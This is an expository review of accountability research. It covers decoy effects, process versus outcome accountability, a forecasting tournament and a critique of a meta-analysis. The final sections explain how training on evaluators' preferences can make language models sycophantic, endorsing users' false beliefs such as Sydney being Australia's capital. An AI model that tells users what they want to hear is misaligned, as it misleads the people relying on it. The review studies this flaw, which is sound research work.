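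Simonson predicted a similar compromise effect. If the shop adds a set rated 9.6 at 900 dollars, the 610-dollar set becomes the middle option and gains buyers relative to the cheapest one. Someone choosing for an evaluator with unknown tastes can't be far wrong with the middle option. It is harder to defend because it is not the best on either price or picture, but Simonson expected safety to matter more. In his experiments, products did tend to gain share when they became the middle option, and both this effect and the decoy effect tended to be stronger among subjects who expected to justify their decisions. Choices of the middle option or the one that beat the decoy were not careless, since they were associated with more elaborate and difficult decisions.

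In these experiments, an audience with unknown preferences made a bias worse, although such an audience had made people more self-critical in the attitude experiments. People who can't tell which answer will please the audience may examine the question more thoroughly, but they may also look for an answer that nobody can criticise, and a decoy or a middle option gives them one.

Whether the compromise effect is an error depends on the aim. Someone buying a television for a family whose preferences he doesn't know may be wise to avoid the extremes. The attraction effect is harder to justify, because the buyer learns nothing about the family's tastes from a television that nobody wants.

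Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013), in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, compared accountability with another way of making people think twice, prompting them to consider that they might regret their choice. The regret prompt removed the decoy effect in an experiment with 62 participants and again in one with 242, which covered both a personal preference and a prediction. Having to justify the choice to others did not reduce the effect and may have increased it. Connolly and colleagues attribute the difference to whom a person is trying to convince. An argument based on the decoy may satisfy someone else, but it is of little use to people asking whether they themselves will be happy with their choice.

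These effects may matter less in real shops than in the laboratory. Most experiments describe products with two numbers, whereas shoppers walk around and look at the screens. *The Limits of Attraction* lists only five studies that found the attraction effect with more realistic products. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) describes the effect as large when options are presented as numbers, and notes that it is unclear why the effect arises only in some domains.

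### Why the same effort helps on one task and hurts on another

According to Lerner and Tetlock, accountability should help when people make errors because they pay too little attention or don't question their first thoughts, provided they could do better without special training. Jurors who forget the later evidence are an example.

Accountability should make no difference when people don't know a rule they need. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among a thousand people, there will be about 50 false alarms and one real case, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Many people assume that person is almost certainly ill. Those who have never learned this calculation probably won't work it out just because they expect an interview, and they may only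 prepare a longer defence of the wrong answer.

Accountability should worsen judgment when the error is using information that ought to be ignored, as in dilution, or preferring whatever is easiest to justify, as in the decoy effect. Tetlock and Mellers list further examples, including a stronger aversion to ambiguity. Many people would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture, even if they may choose the winning colour. If they lose with the first urn, they can at least say that they knew the odds. Tetlock and Mellers also cite research in which accountable people were more easily taken in by superficially plausible but wrong reasoning.

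*Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) developed this into a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, increases it or has no effect. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen make the related point that asking people to justify their judgment process may help only on tasks that require them to weigh and combine all the information.

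Tetlock and Boettger predicted the increase in dilution before they ran their experiment, and Simonson predicted that accountability would strengthen the attraction and compromise effects. These predictions matter because the explanation could otherwise be fitted to almost any result by deciding afterwards what had caused the error. The greater difficulty is applying the explanation outside the laboratory. Researchers know which details are useless because they selected them, but an employer reading a job application usually doesn't know whether a two-year gap matters. Thinking about the gap will correct a hasty first impression if the gap matters and dilute a sound one if it doesn't.

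### Evidence from professionals

Professionals have training and experience that students lack. In the simulated advertising meeting in *Do the Right Thing*, the staff first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements. They then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The experiment varied how informative the research was and whether the staff expected to be accountable for their predictions.

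Accountability led account managers and researchers to give the data more weight, but led creative staff to give it less. Each group probably relied on the method its own superiors respected, since supervisors of account managers and researchers tend to favour numbers and analysis, while supervisors of creative staff tend to favour empathy and personal judgment. This is a subtler kind of conformity than adopting the boss's conclusion, since nobody had told the staff which advertisements to prefer. It could also make it harder for teams that include both groups to agree.

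The staff did better than Tetlock and Boettger's students in one respect. When the research was uninformative, accountable staff relied more on their own judgment, so they seem to have noticed the poor data. But accountability also made them more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. It had made the students slightly less confident, and in Tetlock and Kim's experiment it had brought confidence closer to accuracy. People who must defend a forecast in front of colleagues may have learned that sounding sure helps them, although the experiment did not test this.

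Schillemans adapted the trial of Mr Grey for professionals who make regulatory and legal judgments. The new case concerned the chief executive of a bankrupt semi-public organisation. Participants read nine pieces of evidence that suggested mismanagement and nine that did not, without taking notes or going back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and explained their rating from memory. Schillemans ran separate experiments with 86 students, 77 regulatory professionals, and 85 judges and other legal professionals.

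In the first two experiments, participants gave too much weight to what they had read last, the professionals slightly more so than the students. Tetlock's jurors had favoured the first evidence, but they had two minutes to think before answering, while Schillemans's participants answered straight away. Almost half of the professionals recalled the evidence without any mistakes, compared with 8 per cent of the students.

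Accountability had no detectable effect in these two experiments, and some participants had missed or disregarded the notice that someone would assess their judgments. Schillemans therefore told some of the judges and lawyers in the third experiment that they would have to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors at the workshop. These participants recalled more arguments correctly and made fewer errors than the others, but were no more likely to connect the arguments for and against the executive. The article's summary also says that accountable participants showed no bias towards the latest evidence, but its results section reports no test of this.

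The third experiment gives qualified support to the claim that accountability can make professionals read more carefully. The case had no correct verdict, so better recall does not show that the accountable participants judged it better. After the first attempts failed, Schillemans changed both the participants and the form of accountability, so the improvement may depend on either change. The earlier failures suggest that a line in a set of instructions may not create the expectation on which accountability depends.

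The broadest survey of this research is *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, by Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019). They reviewed 266 behavioural-science experiments published between 1970 and 2016 to draw lessons for public administration. They found many desirable effects on decisions and behaviour, but warn that the results do not always transfer to the public sector. Schillemans, drawing on the same review, reports that 83 per cent of the research took place in laboratories and 73 per cent used students. The most common effect was that people took longer to decide. Effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals, perhaps partly because students are more inclined to do what an experimenter seems to want.

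Most of the later studies Sluga describes also suggested that accountability can improve performance. The studies tested whether it reduced bias in negotiations, kept auditors and salespeople from distorting evidence to fit their early preferences, and curbed people's tendency to rate themselves too highly. However, the researchers generally used the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock had recommended, with early notice and an audience whose views were unknown, so we can infer little from their results about workplaces without those conditions. Sluga's example is the annual appraisal, in which a manager has to justify a rating to an employee who obviously wants a high one. Managers tend to inflate the ratings. Some organisations have a committee review the ratings as well, so that managers must also answer to people who have no wish to see them inflated.

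## Whether people judge better when their process or their results are evaluated

Evaluators can hold people accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how well it turned out (outcome accountability). Supporters of process accountability argue that people control only their methods, so an employer who rewards results is partly rewarding luck. Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people judged only on whether they follow approved practice will make excuses for failure and stop looking for better methods. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock find this dispute in schools, hospitals, auditing and intelligence agencies (*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, 2014).

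In most of the early experiments, people judged better when they were held accountable for their process than for their results. Later researchers could not repeat some of those findings, and in a ten-month forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their results did better.

### The early experiments

People who have put money into a failing project often put in more to try to rescue it, which psychologists call escalating commitment. In 1992, Simonson and Staw compared several ways of stopping this. Some subjects expected to be evaluated on the strategies they used to decide, and others on the results. According to Sluga, those accountable for process put less additional money into the losing course of action. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* recounts that Simonson and Staw thought process accountability made people more vigilant.

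People judged on results also have a motive to keep funding a failing project, because stopping puts the loss on their record, while spending more might still save the project. If they are judged on their process instead, they can stop as soon as they have good reasons to.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with materials and procedure as close to the original as possible and found no effect. They tried again with stronger accountability instructions and more people, and again found no effect. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

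Related experiments have had mixed results. Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013), in *The de-escalation of commitment*, found that people escalated less if they knew before deciding that they would answer to an unknown audience. This agrees with the attitude experiments, but the study did not compare process with outcome accountability. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* proposes that process accountability makes people search for information more fairly, and that this takes time to have an effect. If so, a short session might miss the benefit, but that can't easily explain why a close replication of the original experiment failed. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, tested a different bias, people's irrational tendency to avoid losses, and found in two experiments that neither kind of accountability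 changed it.

In another influential study, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) asked subjects to estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes. Subjects who expected to explain their procedure gave more accurate estimates than those who were held accountable only for accuracy, and their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates offered two explanations for why people were less accurate when accuracy was their explicit goal. In a passage Chang and colleagues quote, they compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, who already wants one and learns nothing about how to do it. They also suggested that people feel more stress when they answer for results they can't fully control, and that stress harms their thinking. Sluga notes that nobody tested the stress explanation for twenty years. Häusser and colleagues then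 measured stress in a 2017 experiment on generating product ideas and found similar levels under process and outcome accountability.

Process accountability did not improve every aspect of judgment in the 1996 study. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that process-accountable subjects used irrelevant information more often, much like the accountable students who read about Robert's tennis.

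People whose interests conflict with their employer's may behave better when they have to explain their process. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which subjects made simulated investments on someone else's behalf. Some risky choices would probably make money for the subject but lose money for the client. Subjects who expected to explain how they had decided made fewer of these choices, apparently because they felt they had less power to act as they liked. Subjects who expected to explain the outcome they were aiming for made more of them.

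### Two advantages that process accountability had in the laboratory

Patil and colleagues argue that the experiments did not compare the two kinds of accountability on equal terms. Subjects under process accountability usually did not know which procedures the evaluator would approve of. Subjects under outcome accountability often knew their standard, for example that researchers would compare their answers with a statistical model's predictions. Not knowing what the evaluator wanted may therefore explain part of the process groups' advantage.

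Organisations, by contrast, usually tell their staff what good procedure is. Employees can then follow the approved steps whether or not they suit the case, just as people adopt the known opinion of an audience. *Do the Right Thing* uses the term "policy bolstering" for similar behaviour by advertising staff who relied on their department's favourite method. Patil and colleagues therefore expect strict process accountability to spread bad practices as readily as good ones.

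The two groups may also have felt differently about the researchers. Process subjects usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that someone is interested in it. Outcome subjects often had no interview and could only earn a bonus for good results, or had an interview about why they had succeeded or failed. Changing a word or two can also make a polite request sound like a demand. Patil and colleagues consider it quite plausible that friendlier treatment explains part of the benefit. An experimenter could test this by giving both groups equally friendly interviews, one about methods and the other about results.

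### Adding up clues and remembering cases

In 2011, de Langhe and colleagues looked for the kind of task on which process accountability helps. Their subjects played a marketing manager predicting the popularity of phones designed for elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, size, shape and keyboard layout. After each prediction, subjects saw how popular the phone was, so they could gradually learn which features mattered.

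In one version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount. Suppose blue is worth two points more than red, and a large phone three points more than a small one. Someone who has learned these values can add up the points for a combination they have never seen. In the other version, a feature's effect depended on the other features. Blue might make a small phone more popular and a large one less popular, so knowing the average value of blue would help little. People often handle such tasks by recalling similar cases and how they turned out.

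Before starting, process subjects were told that they would see one of the phones again, have to justify how they could determine its popularity, and be evaluated only on the quality of their argument. Outcome subjects were told that they would be evaluated only on the accuracy of their predictions. When the phones' features combined additively to determine popularity, process subjects predicted it more accurately than outcome subjects and reported thinking more analytically.

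Accounts of the other, additive version differ. Patil and colleagues write that outcome accountability improved performance, but Sluga, like Hoffmann and colleagues, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate. Sluga later repeated this version after consulting one of the original researchers, so equal accuracy seems the more likely result.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that having to justify a judgment makes people look for rules even when relying on memory would work better. In their first experiment, 144 participants estimated how poisonous bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The effects of these features multiplied, a pattern that people usually learn by remembering examples. Participants judged 25 bugs ten times each and saw the right answer every time.

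After 20 of these 250 judgments, chosen at random, one group had to explain their estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them. The writer had a better chance of winning a 50-euro voucher if the other person's estimate was better. A second group only stated how much each feature had contributed, and a third explained nothing. All three groups then judged 15 new bugs.

The three groups were about equally accurate. Their errors in training were about five times more probable if the instructions made no difference than if they did. Having to justify estimates also did not lead people to rely on rules instead of memory. In a second experiment, the features' effects added up, as in the task where de Langhe and colleagues had found a benefit, but justification again changed neither accuracy nor strategy. It only made people less confident on the trials where they had to justify their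 estimates.

These two experiments don't quite contradict the earlier one. In the first of the two, all participants earned money for accurate estimates, including those who had to justify them. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore tested whether a duty to explain adds anything when people already have a reason to be accurate, whereas de Langhe and colleagues compared a duty to explain with a duty to be accurate. Still, if justification reliably made people think more analytically, the two experiments should have shown some sign of it.

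Sluga's replication of the phone experiment is a closer test. Process subjects again predicted better than outcome subjects and reported more analytical thinking, but both differences were about half the original size, and the range of plausible values for each included zero. The gap on the thinking questionnaire shrank because Sluga's outcome subjects scored higher than the original ones, while the process subjects scored almost the same. In a preliminary study with a different task, Sluga found almost no difference in thinking style.

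Sluga also added a version in which two of the four features had nothing to do with popularity. She found no evidence that process accountability mattered more or less there than in the ordinary version, although the dilution experiments suggest it might do harm. Unlike the students who read about Robert, Sluga's subjects got feedback after every phone, which may have helped them discount the useless features.

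At the end, subjects stated how sure they were of each prediction. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that process accountability brought confidence closer to accuracy, but Sluga found no such benefit. Process subjects seemed to know somewhat more about which features mattered. They also took longer over each phone, by less than half a second on average, though the data are also consistent with their being faster.

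### A ten-month forecasting tournament

All these experiments lasted a single session, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Chang and colleagues wanted to study accountability over months, on questions nobody could answer yet. Their experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015 as part of a forecasting competition sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants were mostly American men, and 94 per cent had completed four years of higher education. They gave probabilities for events such as a long-range missile test by North Korea, wrote down their reasons, and could change their forecasts until each question closed.

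All participants first took a 90-minute online course. It taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, to revise forecasts as time passed, and to review their past mistakes. It also covered politics, including the aims of powerful people and the rules of important institutions. The researchers then randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams of 13.

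Outcome forecasters answered only for their accuracy and could use or ignore the advice from the course. Process forecasters answered only for how they made their forecasts. They received a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers told them that bad luck on a question would not lower it. Hybrid forecasters answered equally for accuracy and process.

Half of the process score came from activity. The researchers used data from the previous three years to find habits that correlated with accuracy, and they chose four: how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they included in their reasons, how many news stories they opened on the site, and how many longer comments they wrote. Forecasters knew roughly how this half worked but not which habits counted.

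The other half came from readers. An average of about eleven other forecasters rated each written explanation from 1 to 5, based on how useful it was for their own forecasts and how well the writer had applied the course. The readers had taken the same course, weren't competing with the writers, and didn't see the forecast that the explanation supported.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, since neither half of the process score measured whether a forecast was right. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened, so lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it happens, the probability was 0.25 too low for the event and 0.25 too high for its not happening, so the score is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Someone who always answers 50 per cent on questions with two options scores 0.5, and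 someone who is completely sure and wrong scores 2.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each condition and scored the averages. They also counted how often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast.

| Accountable for | Brier score of pooled forecasts | Readings after which the reader changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

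On a two-option question, someone who gave the correct answer a probability of about 63 per cent would score 0.277, and someone who gave it about 59 per cent would score 0.330. The process condition differed statistically reliably from each of the other two conditions, but the differences were small.

The differences were even smaller for individual forecasters. On average, process forecasters scored only about 0.018 worse than outcome forecasters. This difference was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers measured error without squaring it. Hybrid forecasters were as accurate as outcome forecasters. The tournament's results are therefore more informative for an agency that averages its analysts' forecasts than for a manager who relies on one analyst.

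The gap between individual process and outcome forecasters also took time to appear. They did about equally well on questions from early in the season, but outcome forecasters did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues think that people who answer for results can experiment and keep what works, whereas those who answer for process keep to the guidelines. If so, a single laboratory session would be too short for outcome accountability to help.

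The guidelines themselves don't seem to have been bad. In every condition, forecasters who reported using them more were also more accurate. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to use them, was the least accurate. One possible explanation is that the habits in the process score were partly signs of something else, such as interest in the news. A person who follows the news out of interest will update often and forecast well, but someone who updates often to raise a process score may not forecast any better. Forecasters did not know exactly which habits counted, so they can't have aimed at them precisely, but they could guess that diligence would raise their scores.

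Feedback is another possible explanation. Outcome forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, whenever one of their questions closed. Process forecasters received a process score once a month. They learned how their questions had turned out but got a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after the season. More of them also dropped out. Among people working alone, 78 per cent of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86 per cent of the outcome group. Chang and colleagues admit that a defender of process accountability could always blame vague guidelines or slow feedback, and that they had only one chance to design each system.

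They also report that forecasters who answered to nobody did much worse, with a pooled score of 0.411 against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable comparison group. This part of the study is weaker. The researchers recruited people for it through press coverage, with fewer entry requirements, and ran it on a separate platform. They describe assigning people randomly after they joined, but also say that assignment to the control group was not random and that the groups were poorly matched. The control group also received no training and no feedback on its forecasts. Training probably didn't cause the gap, because outcome-accountable forecasters without it scored 0.269, about the same as those with it. But the comparison can't separate the effect of accountability from those of feedback and recruiting different people.

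### Explanations that persuade

The process group made the least accurate forecasts but wrote the most persuasive explanations. Its explanations changed readers' forecasts about a quarter more often than the outcome group's. This is unsurprising, since half of the process group's score depended on what readers like these thought of its explanations, while the outcome group gained nothing by explaining its forecasts well.

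When readers changed a forecast after reading an explanation, they became more accurate 85 per cent of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Forecasters judged on their process persuaded more readers, so their explanations would lead to roughly 90 improved forecasts per thousand readings, compared with roughly 70 for forecasters judged on their results. An organisation that wants its staff to learn from each other would therefore gain from judging them on their process, even if the people writing the explanations forecast slightly worse themselves.

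But readers couldn't judge an explanation's quality by how persuasive it was. Readers who followed the explanations that convinced more people did not improve more with each change to their forecasts, as they should have if those explanations had contained better information. Chang and colleagues suspect that people often misjudge how much they are learning from someone else's explanation. These readers were trained forecasters who knew that events would settle each question. Evaluators with less training and no way of finding out who was right would probably find it even harder to tell whether a convincing explanation was correct.

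Hybrid accountability looks like a sensible compromise. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were as accurate as those in the outcome group, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as the process group's. The researchers always weighted process and outcome equally, so it is unknown whether another weighting would work better.

### A meta-analysis and its problems

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments from seven studies, including the tournament. The overall difference was close to zero, at 0.09 standard deviations in favour of outcome accountability. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favour of process accountability.

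Sharon and colleagues then divided the experiments by task complexity. Process accountability was better by 0.96 on the three simple tasks, and outcome accountability was better by 0.48 on the six complex ones. Their explanation is that people doing a simple task have attention to spare for examining their own method, but that this additional work overloads them on a complex task.

The statistical support for this conclusion is weaker than the size of the differences suggests. Heterogeneity, the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences and not chance, was 96 per cent overall. It was 92 per cent among the complex tasks and 84 per cent among the simple ones, so complexity did not explain most of the disagreement between results. The interval around the overall difference is also about as narrow as a single experiment with 1,080 people would give, which suggests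 that the calculation made little or no allowance for that disagreement.

Two doctoral candidates with nursing expertise rated each task from 0 to 3 on how many actions it required, how much coordination those actions needed, and how much the situation changed. The table gives the participant numbers as Sharon and colleagues print them.

| Task | Participants (outcome; process) | Complexity, out of 9 | Class |
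|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | 207; 215 | 3 | High |
| Predicting applicants' performance on abstract work | 39; 40 | 2 | High |
| Predicting applicants' performance on orderly work | 39; 40 | 1 | Low |
| Judging job interviews | 80; 0 | 1 | Low |
| Generating product ideas | 37; 36 | 0 | Low |
| Negotiating a sales contract | 15; 15 | 2 | High |
| Predicting the popularity of phones | 43; 44 | 3 | High |
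| Decision-making simulation, first time | 44; 46 | 3 | High |
| Decision-making simulation, second time | 207; 215 | 2 | High |

No task scored more than 3 out of 9, so "high complexity" means a score of 2 or 3. According to the article's text, the classes depend on the mean score, with 0 or 1 counting as low. If that means the average of the three ratings, all nine tasks should be in the low class. The raters also rated ten months of forecasting world politics no more complex than predicting the popularity of phones from four visible features. A one-point change would move five of the nine experiments into the other class.

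The phone task fits the conclusion badly. Outcome accountability is supposed to help with complex tasks like this one, but by Sluga's account neither version of the task favoured outcome accountability.

The participant numbers also contain errors. The table lists the same pair, 207 and 215, for the tournament and for the second round of the simulation. These numbers belong to the tournament, but the table reverses them. Among people working alone in the tournament, 215 were accountable for outcomes and 207 for process. The first round of the simulation had 90 people, so if the calculation used 422 for the second, it gave that round nearly five times too much weight. The table lists no process participants for one experiment. Its rows add up to 1,362 people, not the stated 1,080, so a reader can't tell which numbers went into the results.

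Sharon and colleagues also left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, because the original article did not report the figures they needed, and the experiment by Simonson and Staw is not among the nine. They advise caution because the studies were few, of moderate quality and reliant on students. Their results make it unlikely that one kind of accountability is better on every task, but they don't establish that complexity determines which kind is better.

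### Methods, luck and feedback

Patil and colleagues' experiments on job applicants point to another explanation. According to Sluga, they found that outcome accountability led to better judgments when the evaluators' standard of good process did not suit the task. A checklist for hiring bookkeepers may lead to hiring the wrong designers, and someone judged only on following the checklist has little reason to set it aside. Even a complex task can have a well-tested procedure, as landing an aircraft does in normal conditions, but the procedure may no longer fit when conditions change. Chang and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which outcome accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed.

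Process accountability should therefore work best where people know which methods produce good results. But Chang and colleagues point out that the more exactly an organisation can write down such a method, the more easily it can give the job to an algorithm. In much of the work that remains, people know only part of the method.

Luck also affects results. Suppose one investment officer makes the right call 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. After ten decisions each, the weaker officer will have the better record about one time in four. After a hundred each, the chance falls to about one in fifteen. An employer who rewards results after a handful of decisions will often reward the wrong person, and the officers may learn the wrong lesson. The tournament offered up to 137 questions, enough for luck to largely even out, whereas a company deciding whether to close a failing factory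 has only one decision to judge.

Near misses can give people more information when there are few outcomes. In an experiment by Markman and Tetlock, people accountable for their process put less money than people accountable for their results into investments that had nearly failed, and more into those that had nearly succeeded. This is sensible if a near failure is a sign that the investment was riskier than it looked, but a mistake if the near failure was only chance.

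People can learn from results only if they hear about them in time. Forecasters in the tournament got clear and repeated feedback, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would do as well with less of it. But feedback is not enough by itself, since outcome accountability gave no advantage in the phone experiments, where both groups saw the right answer after every prediction. The rule in those experiments was simple and stayed the same, so careful reasoning could find it. In world politics the useful clues change, and people who watch their results closely may notice the change sooner.

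These conditions can favor evaluating the process in one field and the results in another. Dam inspection has well-tested methods, and the results of poor work may take decades to appear, so an evaluator should look at the inspector's method. A trader who makes hundreds of small decisions a year has quick results but few reliable rules, so results are the better guide, provided the trader can't improve them at a client's expense. A diplomat planning for the next twenty years has neither a proven method nor timely results, so an evaluator can do little more than ask whether the plan sounds convincing. In the tournament, convincing explanations did not indicate accurate forecasters. Developers must consider similar conditions when choosing whether to reward a language model's steps or its answers, though a model may not respond as people do.

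Organisations often can't tell beforehand how good their methods are or how much luck affects their results. In their National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis, Tetlock and Mellers therefore want agencies to test new accountability rules in phased, controlled field trials to make sure the benefits outweigh the side effects.

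## How training on evaluators' preferences can increase agreement

Training can fit a language model to its evaluators' tastes without anyone describing those evaluators to it. The model produces many answers during training, and the scores all derive from the choices of similar evaluators. If these evaluators share a taste, answers that suit it keep scoring well and become more probable. A subject in one of Tetlock's experiments, by contrast, faced an unknown audience only once. She couldn't find out what it liked, so she prepared for its objections.

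This argument only works if evaluators share tastes. If half of them liked to see a user's opinion confirmed and the other half disliked it equally, their choices would cancel out. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for shared tastes in 15,000 pairs of answers that evaluators had compared for the AI company Anthropic. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers could predict the evaluator's choice from these descriptions alone about 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for a large reward model trained on the same data. Evaluators' tastes therefore seem consistent enough for a model to learn them in training.

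Some of this regularity may come from evaluators' working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may develop the same bias. Developers often check the quality of ratings by seeing whether raters agree, but that can't reveal an error they all make.

Training on evaluators' preferences can teach a model a general habit of finding the user's view in the prompt and endorsing it, which resembles what Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. The habit depends on the prompt because users believe different things, so training can't teach the model what the next user believes. If the prompt contains no view, the model has none to endorse, though it may still have learned to give the confident or detailed answers that evaluators like.

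### How reward changes a model's answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. They start from the model that would strike the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. For any prompt, its probabilities follow this formula:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here e is about 2.718, and β (beta) is the strength of the optimisation, meaning the weight training gives to reward relative to the penalty for change. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to one. If β is 1 and one answer earns a point more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7. A two-point lead multiplies it by about 7.4.

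Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the original model endorses this belief in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. For simplicity, suppose also that every endorsement earns the same reward, every correction earns the same lower reward, and β times the difference between the two rewards is 1.

1. The endorsing answers start with a share of 0.30, and the formula multiplies this by 2.718 relative to the corrections, which gives 0.815.
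2. The corrections keep their 0.70.
3. The two add up to 1.515, so the endorsing answers now make up 0.815 ÷ 1.515, or about 54 per cent.

If the corrections earn more reward by the same margin, the share of responses endorsing the mistake falls to about 14 per cent. The table also shows the results for a model that initially endorses the mistake only 1 per cent of the time, and for much stronger optimisation.

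| Share endorsing the false belief at the start | Corrections earn more (β × gap = 1) | Agreement earns more (β × gap = 1) | Agreement earns more (β × gap = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 60% |

When β times the gap is 1, the first model's agreement rises by 24 percentage points and the second's by less than two. Shapira and colleagues show that the change depends on the product of the two starting shares, which is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. They conclude that training hardly affects a model that is confident of the answer regardless of what the user believes. However, the last column shows that strong enough optimisation can make even a rare answer the usual one. The only exception is an answer that the model never gives, because its starting share of zero stays zero when multiplied by any reward.

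In practice, agreeing answers don't all earn the same reward, and the formula gives disproportionate weight to those that score highest. Suppose half of a model's answers endorse a mistake and the other half correct it. Nine in ten of the endorsements earn nothing, but one in ten is unusually charming and earns 3 points. Every correction earns 0.5, so corrections earn more on average (0.5 against 0.3). With weak optimisation (a β of 0.1), agreement falls very slightly, to 49.6 per cent. With a β of 1, the charming answers get so much weight that agreement rises to 64 per cent, although a developer who compared only the average rewards would have expected it to fall.

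Developers can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In a method called best-of-N, they sample several answers, score them and give the user the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that this increases agreement under a similar condition, when agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with the highest scores.

All these results describe perfect optimisation with unlimited data. Real training only approximates these conditions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations could change the size of the effect or interact with other flaws in the reward.

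### How evaluators' bias enters the reward

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains it. In rewards that developers learn from people's choices, Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, can't show whether evaluators prefer agreement or correction.

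For each mixed pair, they convert the share of evaluators who prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, the lead in reward that would predict this share in the Bradley–Terry model. This number is negative if most evaluators prefer the correction. They then average it over all the mixed pairs. If the average is positive, agreeing answers earn more reward on average, and weak optimisation makes the model agree more. The result is exact when the Bradley–Terry model fits evaluators' choices, and still holds with a small misfit if the bias is large enough.

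The type of answer that wins most comparisons can still have a lower average reward. Suppose evaluators compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They prefer nine of the agreeing answers by 60 to 40, but the tenth is so bad that 99 per cent of them choose the correction. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are then slightly negative (−0.09), so agreement has a lower average reward than the correction.

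A weak preference for agreement among evaluators can also make a model much more sycophantic. If 55 per cent of evaluators prefer agreement in every mixed pair, the reward gap is only 0.2. With a β of 5, this raises agreement from 30 to 54 per cent, as in the worked example.

Training on evaluators' preferences can increase agreement with users even if the evaluators don't favour one side of a debate. An evaluator might prefer supportive answers whether the user thinks a vaccine is dangerous or exaggerates its benefits. Balancing the political opinions in the prompts would not remove this bias, because answers would still get a higher reward for agreeing with the user.

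Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why evaluators might prefer a false but agreeable answer. Evaluators may find it kinder to the user, even when they know it is false, or they may share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

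### How often reward models favour agreement

They tested how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had compiled and added a user who was mistaken. In one version the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in the other the user doubted the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored all 128.

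On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged the first answer. The results were similar for reward models with different designs.

The researchers then tested whether these scores predicted another language model's behaviour under best-of-N, which picks the best of N answers. As N increased, the model agreed more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher. They also found more sycophancy in the model after reinforcement learning than before it.

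These results support the predicted link between reward and behaviour. Reward models also scored corrections above agreement on most prompts, so optimisation should often make a model more truthful. The researchers did not examine the human ratings used to train the reward models, so we can't conclude from the experiments that rater bias caused agreement to score higher on some prompts. They also instructed the language model to agree or correct, so its answers may differ from those it would normally give.

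### Whether people prefer agreeable answers

Sharma and colleagues analyzed evaluators' choices and found that, all else being equal, evaluators were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. Matching those beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of evaluators' choices, but even the strongest predictors changed an answer's chance of being preferred by only about 6 percentage points. Evaluators were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

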